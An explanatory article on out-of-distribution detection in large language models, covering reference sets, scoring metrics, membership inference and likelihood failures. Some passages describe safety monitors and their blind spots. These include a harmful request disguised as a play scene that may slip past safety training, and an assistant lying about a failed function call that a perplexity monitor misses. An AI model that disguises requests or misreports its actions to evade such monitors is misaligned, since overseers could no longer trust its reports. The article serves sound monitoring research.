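# Out-of-distribution detection in large language models

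## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that differ from its training data or from the data its operators expect. In an example from Hofmann, Huber and colleagues' *AP-OOD* (2026), a model that summarizes news articles receives a cooking recipe. It may answer with a confident but useless summary. A detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs so that the operator can withhold the answer, ask a person to look, or collect new training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the task more useful and harder to define.

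An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures only whether a conversation resembles earlier data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a guard model, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. The paper's benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili. A detector can correctly flag one of these as unusual, but the flag would be a false alarm if it were taken as a warning of harm.

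### Tokens, loss and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the word "positive" may consist of the tokens "posi" and "tive" (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*). At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

A model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the text's tokens. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39 ≈ 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidate tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. A high loss or perplexity means the model predicted the text poorly.

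The model computes these probabilities from the input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and passes on a revised vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Similar texts tend to produce activations that lie close together, so researchers can use activations to measure how unusual a text is.

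### What counts as out of distribution

A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as a stated reference set, the collection of texts that stands for "normal". Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). The same text can be either, depending on the reference set. Shakespeare is OOD relative to a collection of simple children's stories but ID relative to a collection of Elizabethan drama. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) use the model's training set as the reference set, while *OpenOOD* (2022), a set of benchmarks for image classifiers, defines the distribution according to the application. Choosing a reference set for a language model is a separate problem.

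There is also a mathematical definition. Hofmann and colleagues write p_ID(x) for the probability density of an input x under the source of normal data and call x OOD when p_ID(x) < ε, for some small number ε. Nobody knows this density for real language, so a detector uses a score that should rank texts in roughly the same order. A rare but legitimate request comes from the normal source but has a low density, so it can be OOD under this definition and not under the other, and a detector may well flag it.

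Texts can differ from the reference set in form or content. Covariate shift changes the vocabulary, style or domain of the inputs but not the relevant categories. Semantic shift introduces a new kind of content. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which calls covariate shift "background shift", gives an example of each. A model trained to rate film reviews faces covariate shift when it receives book reviews, because words of praise such as "beautifully" carry over while "book" replaces "movie". A flight-booking assistant faces semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers, because none of its categories covers the request.

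The distinction matters in practice because covariate shift is sometimes harmless. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, and it was right on 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews, a domain it had never seen. Another of their classifiers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy on a different dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many applications need a model that copes with mild covariate shift more than they need to detect it. But detection may still be useful when performance could drop on familiar objects, as in the example of a vision system at night in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024). An OOD flag is therefore evidence that an input differs from the training data, but it doesn't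 show whether the difference will cause errors.

Papers use the term "OOD detection" differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on semantic shift. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) reserves "OOD detection" for semantic shift and uses "anomaly detection" for covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) brings both tasks into one framework with novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition. Given a stated reference set, both kinds of shift fall under the same definition.

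OOD texts also differ in their distance from the reference set. Near-OOD texts resemble it in style and topic, while far-OOD texts clearly do not. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the reference set holds requests to a bank such as "I would like to make a transfer". The question "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD because the same customer could ask it of the same bank, but with a different intent. If the reference set holds film reviews, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. On image benchmarks, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) found that detectors often performed much worse on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD ones.

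### Score and threshold

Almost every detector has two parts, a score and a threshold. The score s(x) gives each text x a single number, which is higher the less normal the text looks. It need not be a probability or have an upper limit. The detector flags x if s(x) is greater than the threshold λ. Some papers reverse the direction. Arora and colleagues, for example, use the reciprocal of perplexity, so low values indicate OOD texts. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which direction each one uses.

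A small example shows how to measure a detector. Suppose the score is the loss, three normal texts score 2.1, 2.4 and 3.6, and three OOD texts score 2.8, 3.3 and 4.1. Recall is the share of OOD texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal texts that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | OOD texts flagged | Recall | Normal texts flagged | FPR |
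|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.8, 3.3, 4.1 | 3/3 | 3.6 | 1/3 |
| 3.0 | 3.3, 4.1 | 2/3 | 3.6 | 1/3 |
| 3.8 | 4.1 | 1/3 | none | 0 |

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random normal one, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Three OOD texts and three normal texts make 9 pairs. The OOD texts at 2.8 and 3.3 each score higher than the same two normal texts, and the one at 4.1 scores higher than all three. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

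Another common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. Arora and colleagues count OOD texts as positive. Catching 95% of the three OOD texts here means catching all of them, so the threshold must be just below 2.8. One of the three normal texts is then a false positive, which gives an FPR95 of 33%. Lang and colleagues report that ID texts are usually the positive class. Under that convention, the threshold must be 3.6 to accept all three normal texts, and a false positive is an OOD text that passes as normal. Two of the three do, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. The AUROC is 0.78 under both conventions.

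Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that accuracy is a poor measure because a detector can score well by always guessing the more common class. If one text in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The AUROC avoids this problem but does not reflect how rare OOD texts are. In the earlier example, the threshold of 2.6 flags four texts, three of them OOD, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 75%. If there were 300 normal texts alongside the same three OOD texts, and recall and FPR did not change, the detector would flag 100 normal texts along with the three OOD ones, and precision would fall to about 3%. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

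### From classifiers to language models

Hendrycks and Gimpel worked with classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a short list of classes. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in 10 classes, and Reuters 8, which has nearly 8,000 news stories on eight subjects. The last step of such a classifier, called a softmax, gives each class a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest probability as the model's confidence and treated low confidence as a sign that the input was OOD.

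Leaving some classes out of training is a simple way to create OOD texts. When a model was trained on six of eight Reuters subjects, its confidence separated stories on those six from stories on the other two with an AUROC of 0.92. With 15 newsgroup subjects in training and five left out, the AUROC was 0.75. Another model was trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

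One of their results shows why a detector needs normal texts for comparison. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90. Without real digits for comparison, the 91% would have suggested that the noise was a digit.

In this setting, the reference set is clearly the training set, which researchers can open, count and clear of overlaps with the test data. Lang and colleagues accordingly formalize the task with training data labeled 1 to K and an extra class, K + 1, for everything new at test time.

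Little of this carries over to a large language model, partly because there are no class labels. Hofmann and colleagues observe that many existing methods assume a classifier, whereas a language model generates text and has no component that outputs class probabilities. Liu and colleagues worked around this for classification tasks by reading the probability of the first token of each class name ("posi" for "positive") and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Their method requires a predefined list of classes, which most uses of a chatbot don't have.

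A language model's output is also open-ended. A classifier that meets an odd input makes one wrong choice from its list, but a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so errors can spread and grow along the sequence, as Lang and colleagues warn. Hofmann and colleagues cite a summarizer trained on BBC articles that often answered CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Open-ended output also gives a detector more to check. Feng and colleagues test unusual prompts separately from ordinary prompts with unusual responses, such as extreme flattery of the user. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts changes in the goals and form of an interaction as distribution shift, along with changes in the input.

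The largest difference is the training corpus. Developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens, and outsiders often do not know what the corpus contains. Even with full access, nobody could read it all, so it is hard to verify that a given text is unlike the training data. Suresh and colleagues therefore first trained a small model only on short synthetic stories without typing errors, so that a misspelt word was almost certainly new to it. Feng and colleagues define OOD relative to a restricted set of later training data and accept that pretraining may have covered some of their test material.

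Language models still need out-of-distribution detection after broad training. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), they withstand mild covariate shift fairly well but can fail abruptly under severe shift, such as a change of language or very specialized jargon. A result from Suresh and colleagues suggests that models withstand mild shift less well than this. When they put one typing error in each of 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%.

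### Three kinds of score

Loss-based scores use the model's output probabilities and rise when the model predicts a text poorly or spreads its probability over many tokens. Distance-based scores measure how far a text's activations lie from those of the reference set. The best-known of these, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance from the mean relative to the data's spread in each direction. Other scores use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These scores rise when the SAE uses many features, uses rare ones, or reconstructs the activation poorly.

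The SAE score and the Mahalanobis distance have more in common than Suresh and colleagues suggest. They argue that entropy (a loss-based score) and the Mahalanobis distance depend on the data and may have been enough for small networks with limited, static training sets, while SAEs capture something inherent in the model. But in their own comparison, they computed both the Mahalanobis distance and the SAE score from the sixth-layer activations of their small model, so both scores are based on the model's internal representations. Both also depend on a set of normal texts, which supplies the mean and spread for the Mahalanobis distance, and the typical reconstruction error and the frequency of each feature for the SAE score. The two scores differ in how they describe an activation. The Mahalanobis distance treats it as a point inside or outside a cloud of other points, while the SAE treats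 it as a list of active features with an unexplained remainder.

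## Deciding what counts as in-distribution

Every detection method requires someone to decide which texts count as in-distribution. For a small classifier, the natural choice is the training set. This works badly for a large language model because the training set is so large that it contains texts similar to almost any input, and because the developer usually keeps it secret.

The Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count as 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of a later model, Olmo 3, for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions. They counted a text as a duplicate if it posed the same task in other words, posed a broader task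 that included it, or supplied the key idea. They searched all of the post-training data, the smaller datasets that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but only 1% of the pretraining data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job. They found no duplicates for MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, but there could be some in the 99% of the pretraining data they didn't search.

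Outsiders cannot attempt such a search for most models. The developers of Llama and Qwen, for example, do not release their training data, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench*. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between ID and OOD "blurry" for models trained on web-scale corpora. This also complicates testing. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a model can look robust to new inputs merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

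### Four possible reference sets

The most literal reference set is the pretraining corpus. A flag then means that the model learned from little or no text like this, so its predictions may be poor. The tester needs the corpus or a stand-in for it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity as a stand-in, assuming that a model assigns low probability to kinds of text it rarely saw. The paper checked this on OLMo by counting how often short sequences from its test statements occurred in the published corpus. Across a dozen versions of one dataset, altered with typos and other changes, average perplexity tended to fall as the logarithm of the average count rose, with a correlation of −0.69. Perplexity therefore tracks familiarity only loosely, and a correlation between averages for whole datasets is weaker evidence about any single text. Even a perfect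 comparison with the pretraining corpus would not show whether the developer had trained the model to handle the text safely.

A developer can use the fine-tuning or safety-training data as the reference set. A flag then means that the training data contained few or no similar conversations. Outsiders usually don't have this data, so they have to train their own monitor on data they control, as Feng and colleagues did with about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. An unflagged conversation can still be harmful, because harmful conversations may closely resemble the training examples.

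A company that deploys someone else's model may care more about the service it offers than about how the model was made. Its reference set is a sample of the requests it wants to serve, and a flag means that a request falls outside that service. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related mechanism in Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots. It turns each prompt into a vector, finds the most similar stored requests, and uses them to choose how the dialogue should continue. The deployer can collect such examples without access to the training data, but covering every legitimate request is harder. Lang and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate all the intents that users of a dialogue system may have, so some flags will fall on legitimate requests that nobody thought to include. The model may also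 be able to handle a flagged request well, such as a request for a sonnet sent to a bank's assistant.

The intended domain can be very broad. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector only on a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections, and treated any large departure from them as a potential threat. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the safe prompts came from the same corpus as the reference set and the harmful texts from a different dataset, so the detector may partly have separated two genres rather than safe text from harmful text.

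Researchers can remove the uncertainty about the training data by training a small model on a corpus they know in full, as Suresh and colleagues did with typo-free stories. They can then check every flag against the corpus. This takes little compute, since their model had only 25 million parameters. But the results may not carry over to a model trained on thousands of times more text, including many typos.

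### The same four inputs under each reference set

Consider how four inputs fare under each of these reference sets:

- a harmless question in Swahili
- a children's story with typos in most of its words
- a request for dangerous instructions, disguised as a scene for a play
- a news report about an election held after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends

Suppose that the model had broad pretraining and mostly English safety training. The deployer is a Kenyan news service that answers questions about current events in English and Swahili. The small corpus consists of correctly spelt children's stories in English. The likely classifications are as follows:

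| Input | Pretraining corpus | Safety-training data | Deployer's domain | Small known corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in Swahili | ID, but rare | OOD | ID | Far-OOD |
| Story full of typos | Near-OOD: typos are common, but not this many | Probably OOD | OOD | Near-OOD |
| Disguised harmful request | Probably ID | OOD if the disguise is new | OOD | Far-OOD |
| News from after the cutoff | Near-OOD: familiar form, new events | Near-OOD: ordinary request, new events | ID | Far-OOD |

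The small corpus of children's stories gives the clearest answers, but it makes all other kinds of text OOD. Only the deployer's domain makes the late news fully in-distribution, because a news service has to handle new events.

Whether a monitor flags Swahili text can depend heavily on the reference set. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that combined a safety classifier with a distance-based score flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the share fell to 7.6%.

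Ganguly and colleagues, by contrast, report that a detector fitted only on English text worked about equally well in more than 14 languages. The two results may not conflict. They measured how well the detector separated harmful texts from safe ones, and they say the safe examples for each benchmark came from their own held-out corpus. If they took the safe examples for the language tests from the same corpus, a detector that flagged all non-English text would also have scored well.

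Suresh and colleagues also treat typos as OOD for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had a typo. The drop shows that typos harm the model's performance, but not that they were missing from its training data, which included web text and so almost certainly contained them.

### Common in pretraining, new to safety training

The disguised harmful request is probably ID for pretraining and OOD for safety training. The web is full of play scripts, villains' speeches and chemistry lessons, and pretraining teaches a model to continue such texts, not to refuse when a user combines them to obtain dangerous instructions. Developers teach refusal later, with far less text. *OLMoTrace* lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data and 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a ratio of almost 2,900 to 1. Many kinds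 of text that are common in pretraining data can therefore be rare or absent in post-training data.

Feng and colleagues use this argument to justify withholding certain kinds of failure only from their restricted training set. They think a safety classifier learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training. Their classifiers often missed the withheld failures, which suggests that exposure to descriptions of a behaviour is not enough for a classifier to recognize it as unsafe. A detector that uses the pretraining corpus as its reference set would probably let the disguised request through for the same reason.

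### Searching the corpora of open models

When a developer publishes the training data, anyone with enough storage can check whether a text is in it. *OLMoTrace* compares a model's answers with the model's full training data. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a passage, the program looks up where the passage would fall in that order and compares it with the two neighbouring entries. Finding all the matches in an answer of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 7% of the usual size and indexed 46 terabytes of Internet text in 50 days on one machine.

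Both systems find only exact matches, so small changes can hide a text's source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the *OLMoTrace* method on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and in passages of more than 15 tokens the method performed much worse than one designed to handle such changes. The story full of typos would cause the same problem. Even if the corpus contained the correctly spelt original, a search might find only short phrases that thousands of other documents share.

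Paraphrases are even harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the semantic duplicates they had found through the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. Most of these filters look for shared strings of text, and no single one removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Their own method used vectors to compare texts by meaning, then used a language model to judge the closest pairs. It found far more duplicates, but computing the vectors for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end chips, which helps explain why they only sampled the pretraining data. A search can therefore prove that the corpus contains a particular text, but it can't rule out similar texts.

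### Testing whether a text was in the training data

If the corpus is secret, a tester can try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in it. This is called membership inference. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is low, since training on a text lowers its loss. A reliable test would let outsiders sort texts into seen and unseen without access to the corpus.

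*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites several early studies that reported promising AUROCs of about 0.8. But these studies used the training cutoff to find non-members, so their non-members were newer than their members. In one such benchmark, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. Wang and colleagues describe a simple classifier that used only the words in each article, without the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members with a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best membership test proposed on WikiMIA. A test could therefore do well on this benchmark by detecting when an article was written.

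To remove this confound, Wang and colleagues used models whose developers had published the order of the training data and saved copies of the model during training. They took a copy from partway through training and counted the texts it had already processed as members and the texts still to come as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups did not differ in age or topic. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

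Tests that use more compute do better. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters. To test a text, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of 128 other models, some trained with the text and some without it. When the target model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, though it did not fall steadily with size. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the results are weak because larger models train on more data with fewer repetitions, so each text leaves less of a trace. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

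The most carefully controlled test comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B with documents of their own added. They paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The original model, trained on the same data without the insertions, was a nearly ideal comparison. They also searched the entire training corpus for overlaps of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidates that the corpus already contained.

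For documents inserted into the training data once, loss alone had an AUROC of 0.519, and the best test without a comparison model reached 0.566. Comparison with the original model raised this to 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 0.2% of the tested texts were in the training data, more than 99% of the texts flagged at that rate would be false positives.

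The same evidence is much stronger for a collection. With the original model for comparison, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted half had been in training. With a model trained on the same data in a different order, 14 pairs were enough. But Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs with the published copy from before this training stage, which is the kind of comparison model outsiders can most easily obtain. Repetition helped here too. When each paper was inserted eight times, they could identify about 79% of the papers individually at the same 1% false positive rate, although that estimate comes from only about 100 pairs.

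All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial systems. But on current evidence, an outsider cannot reliably tell whether a model was trained on a particular text if its training corpus is secret.

### Texts from after the cutoff

One obvious way around this problem is to use texts written after the training cutoff. If the cutoff date is correct, the model cannot have trained on them, and an outsider needs to know only the date. These texts also matter in practice. Lang and colleagues argue that language models still need OOD detection because their knowledge stops at the cutoff while the world keeps changing.

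But a text can be new without being unusual. A report on next year's election will use much the same language as reports on the last one, apart from some names and events. The word-based classifier did so well on WikiMIA because at least six years separated the benchmark's two groups of articles. That gap makes WikiMIA a poor test of membership, though a reasonable example of distribution shift. An article written a week after the cutoff would probably be much harder to distinguish from older ones.

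Banaei and colleagues measured how much training on similar texts lowers a model's loss on a new one. Most of the text they inserted into the training data came from scientific papers. Loss on held-out papers fell by an average of 0.042 per token, and inserting a paper once lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. Training on similar papers therefore had a larger effect than training once on the paper itself.

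Membership inference can go wrong because a low loss may only mean that the model has seen similar texts. An OOD detector is meant to measure that similarity, so loss could still be a useful OOD score even though it is a poor test of whether a particular text was in the training data.

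## Scoring by loss and output probability

A model computes output probabilities every time it runs, so scores based on them need little extra computation. Researchers designed the earliest ones for classifiers. Later scores use the probability that a generative model assigns to the whole input. These suit language models better, but they can fail because a model sometimes assigns higher probability to out-of-distribution inputs than to inputs like its training data.

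### Confidence scores for classifiers

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers f_1, …, f_K, called logits. The softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

Three common scores use either the probabilities or the logits. With the signs below, each is higher when the input looks less normal.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | s(x) = −max p_i |
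| Entropy | s(x) = −Σ p_i log p_i |
| Logit energy | s(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i) |

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one picture the logits 8, 3 and 3, and another 5, 0 and 0. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both pictures get probabilities of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. They have the same maximum probability and entropy (0.08). But the logit energy is −8.01 for the first picture and −5.01 for the second, so the second is less normal only by the energy score.

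Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability on networks that are tiny by current standards. Their classifier of handwritten digits had three layers of 256 units, and the one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was a 40-layer image network. For IMDB film reviews, they used a linear classifier that averaged 50-dimensional word vectors. Its confidence separated film reviews from customer reviews of other products with an AUROC of 0.95. Confidence is useful for ranking inputs, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty, as in the example above, where a lead of 5 gave a probability of 98.7%.

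They also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution. This equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so for a fixed K it ranks inputs in exactly the opposite order to entropy. On the same small networks, its AUROCs closely followed those of the maximum probability, so the choice between entropy and maximum probability made little difference.

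Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the logit energy in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They point out that the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a maximum probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

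Their tests used a WideResNet, another image network, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the house-number dataset SVHN as the normal data. For CIFAR-10, they set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, then tested images from six other datasets. On average, 51.0% of these passed as normal with softmax confidence and 33.0% with energy. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, so much of the gain was specific to that threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, 73.6% of the OOD images still passed with energy.

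Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the input, because training lowers the energy of training examples. But adding the same constant to all the logits for an input changes its energy without changing the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the energy. Familiar images usually have lower energy in these networks, but this is an empirical finding that might not hold for other networks.

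A language model also ends in a softmax, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary, so a tester can compute all three scores at every position. But the scores no longer measure the same thing, because uncertainty about the next token is often normal in open-ended text. After "My sister's name is", a good model should spread its probability over many names, so the entropy is high although the text is ordinary.

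### When foreign data looks more likely than the training data

A generative model is a more direct approach because it assigns a probability, or a probability density, to the input itself. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training such a model on normal data and distrusting any input the model gives a low density. This method needs no class labels and closely matches the definition of OOD as p_ID(x) < ε, with the model's estimate replacing the unknown density.

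In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that scoring by loss can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model of images, on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles. They then measured its average loss on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on pictures of house numbers from SVHN. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The losses are in bits per dimension (bits per number in the image), and a lower loss means a higher likelihood.

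| Training data | Loss on new images from the same dataset | Loss on foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

In both cases, the model assigned the foreign images a higher likelihood, and therefore a lower loss, than even the training images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have rated the house-number images as more normal than the training data.

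A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder failed in the same way as Glow. Of the three, the PixelCNN is the closest to a language model, because it predicts an image one value at a time from the values before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

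A difference in variance may explain this asymmetry. The pixel values of SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10's images have similar means, but those of the house numbers vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues showed mathematically that, for a simplified version of Glow, this difference predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's parameters. The prediction relies on an approximation, but it also implies that making images greyer should raise their likelihood, and it did. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

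### The typical set

A model can assign its highest density to images it would almost never produce. A Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how. If each coordinate is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre.

A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The sum therefore averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Almost all samples lie near a radius of √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and about 95% lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the centre is e^500 times higher than at radius 31.6, but the region near the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is the typical set.

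Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the house numbers are like points near the centre, with high density even though the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like them. If so, a detector should flag inputs with unusually low loss as well as unusually high loss. Their test flags an input, or a batch of inputs, if its loss differs from the average training loss by more than ε, a threshold set using held-out normal data.

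In the Gaussian example, the test would flag the centre because its negative log-density is 500 below average. On images, the test detected the OOD data in several of the difficult cases, but the result could vary drastically with the kind of generative model, even for the same pair of datasets. The test also cannot detect an OOD input whose loss is close to the average for in-distribution data.

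*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) offers a rival explanation, arguing that the models are wrong about the data. In a one-dimensional example, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks near 0, although values near 0 are highly atypical of the data. A more flexible model would correct this mistake, whereas the Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions describes its own samples perfectly and still has its highest density where there are no samples. Both explanations can be true, since a model may fit poorly and also have a typical set away from its densest region. But the paper also reports that more elaborate likelihood-based tests failed to detect OOD images effectively, so accounting for typicality probably doesn't fully solve the problem.

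The same effect can occur in sequences of tokens. Consider 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence is all heads, with a loss of 0.51 per toss. But a typical sequence has about 600 heads and a loss of 0.67 per toss, and a run of 1,000 heads would be good evidence of a different coin. Coin tosses are independent, whereas the words in a text depend heavily on one another, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that it is hard to extend the typical set beyond simple cases such as independent components.

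### Length and averaging in text

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of this product is the total loss. Both the total loss and the average loss per token can cause a detector to misclassify text.

The total loss grows with length. A normal text of 300 tokens with an average loss of 2 has a total loss of 600, while an odd sentence of 10 tokens with an average loss of 4 has a total of only 40. A detector that uses the total would flag the normal text first. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues observed this in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2025) with Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. The normal texts were newsgroup posts, and the OOD texts were much shorter extracts from film reviews. The total likelihood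 had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair of normal and OOD texts the wrong way round. Reversing the score would have given 0.992, but only because the OOD texts were shorter.

Average loss and perplexity avoid most of this problem, but many ordinary tokens can dilute the effect of a few odd ones. Suppose a text has 195 tokens with a loss of 2 and five with a loss of 9. The average loss is (195 × 2 + 5 × 9) / 200 = 2.175. This gives a perplexity of about 8.8, compared with about 7.4 if every token had a loss of 2. An ordinary text that is slightly harder to predict, with a loss of 2.2 on every token, has a perplexity of 9.0 and would be flagged first. Yet five tokens are enough to change an account number or state that a failed payment succeeded. Feng and colleagues found that this dilution limited how well perplexity worked as part of a safety monitor when an assistant lied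 about a failed function call.

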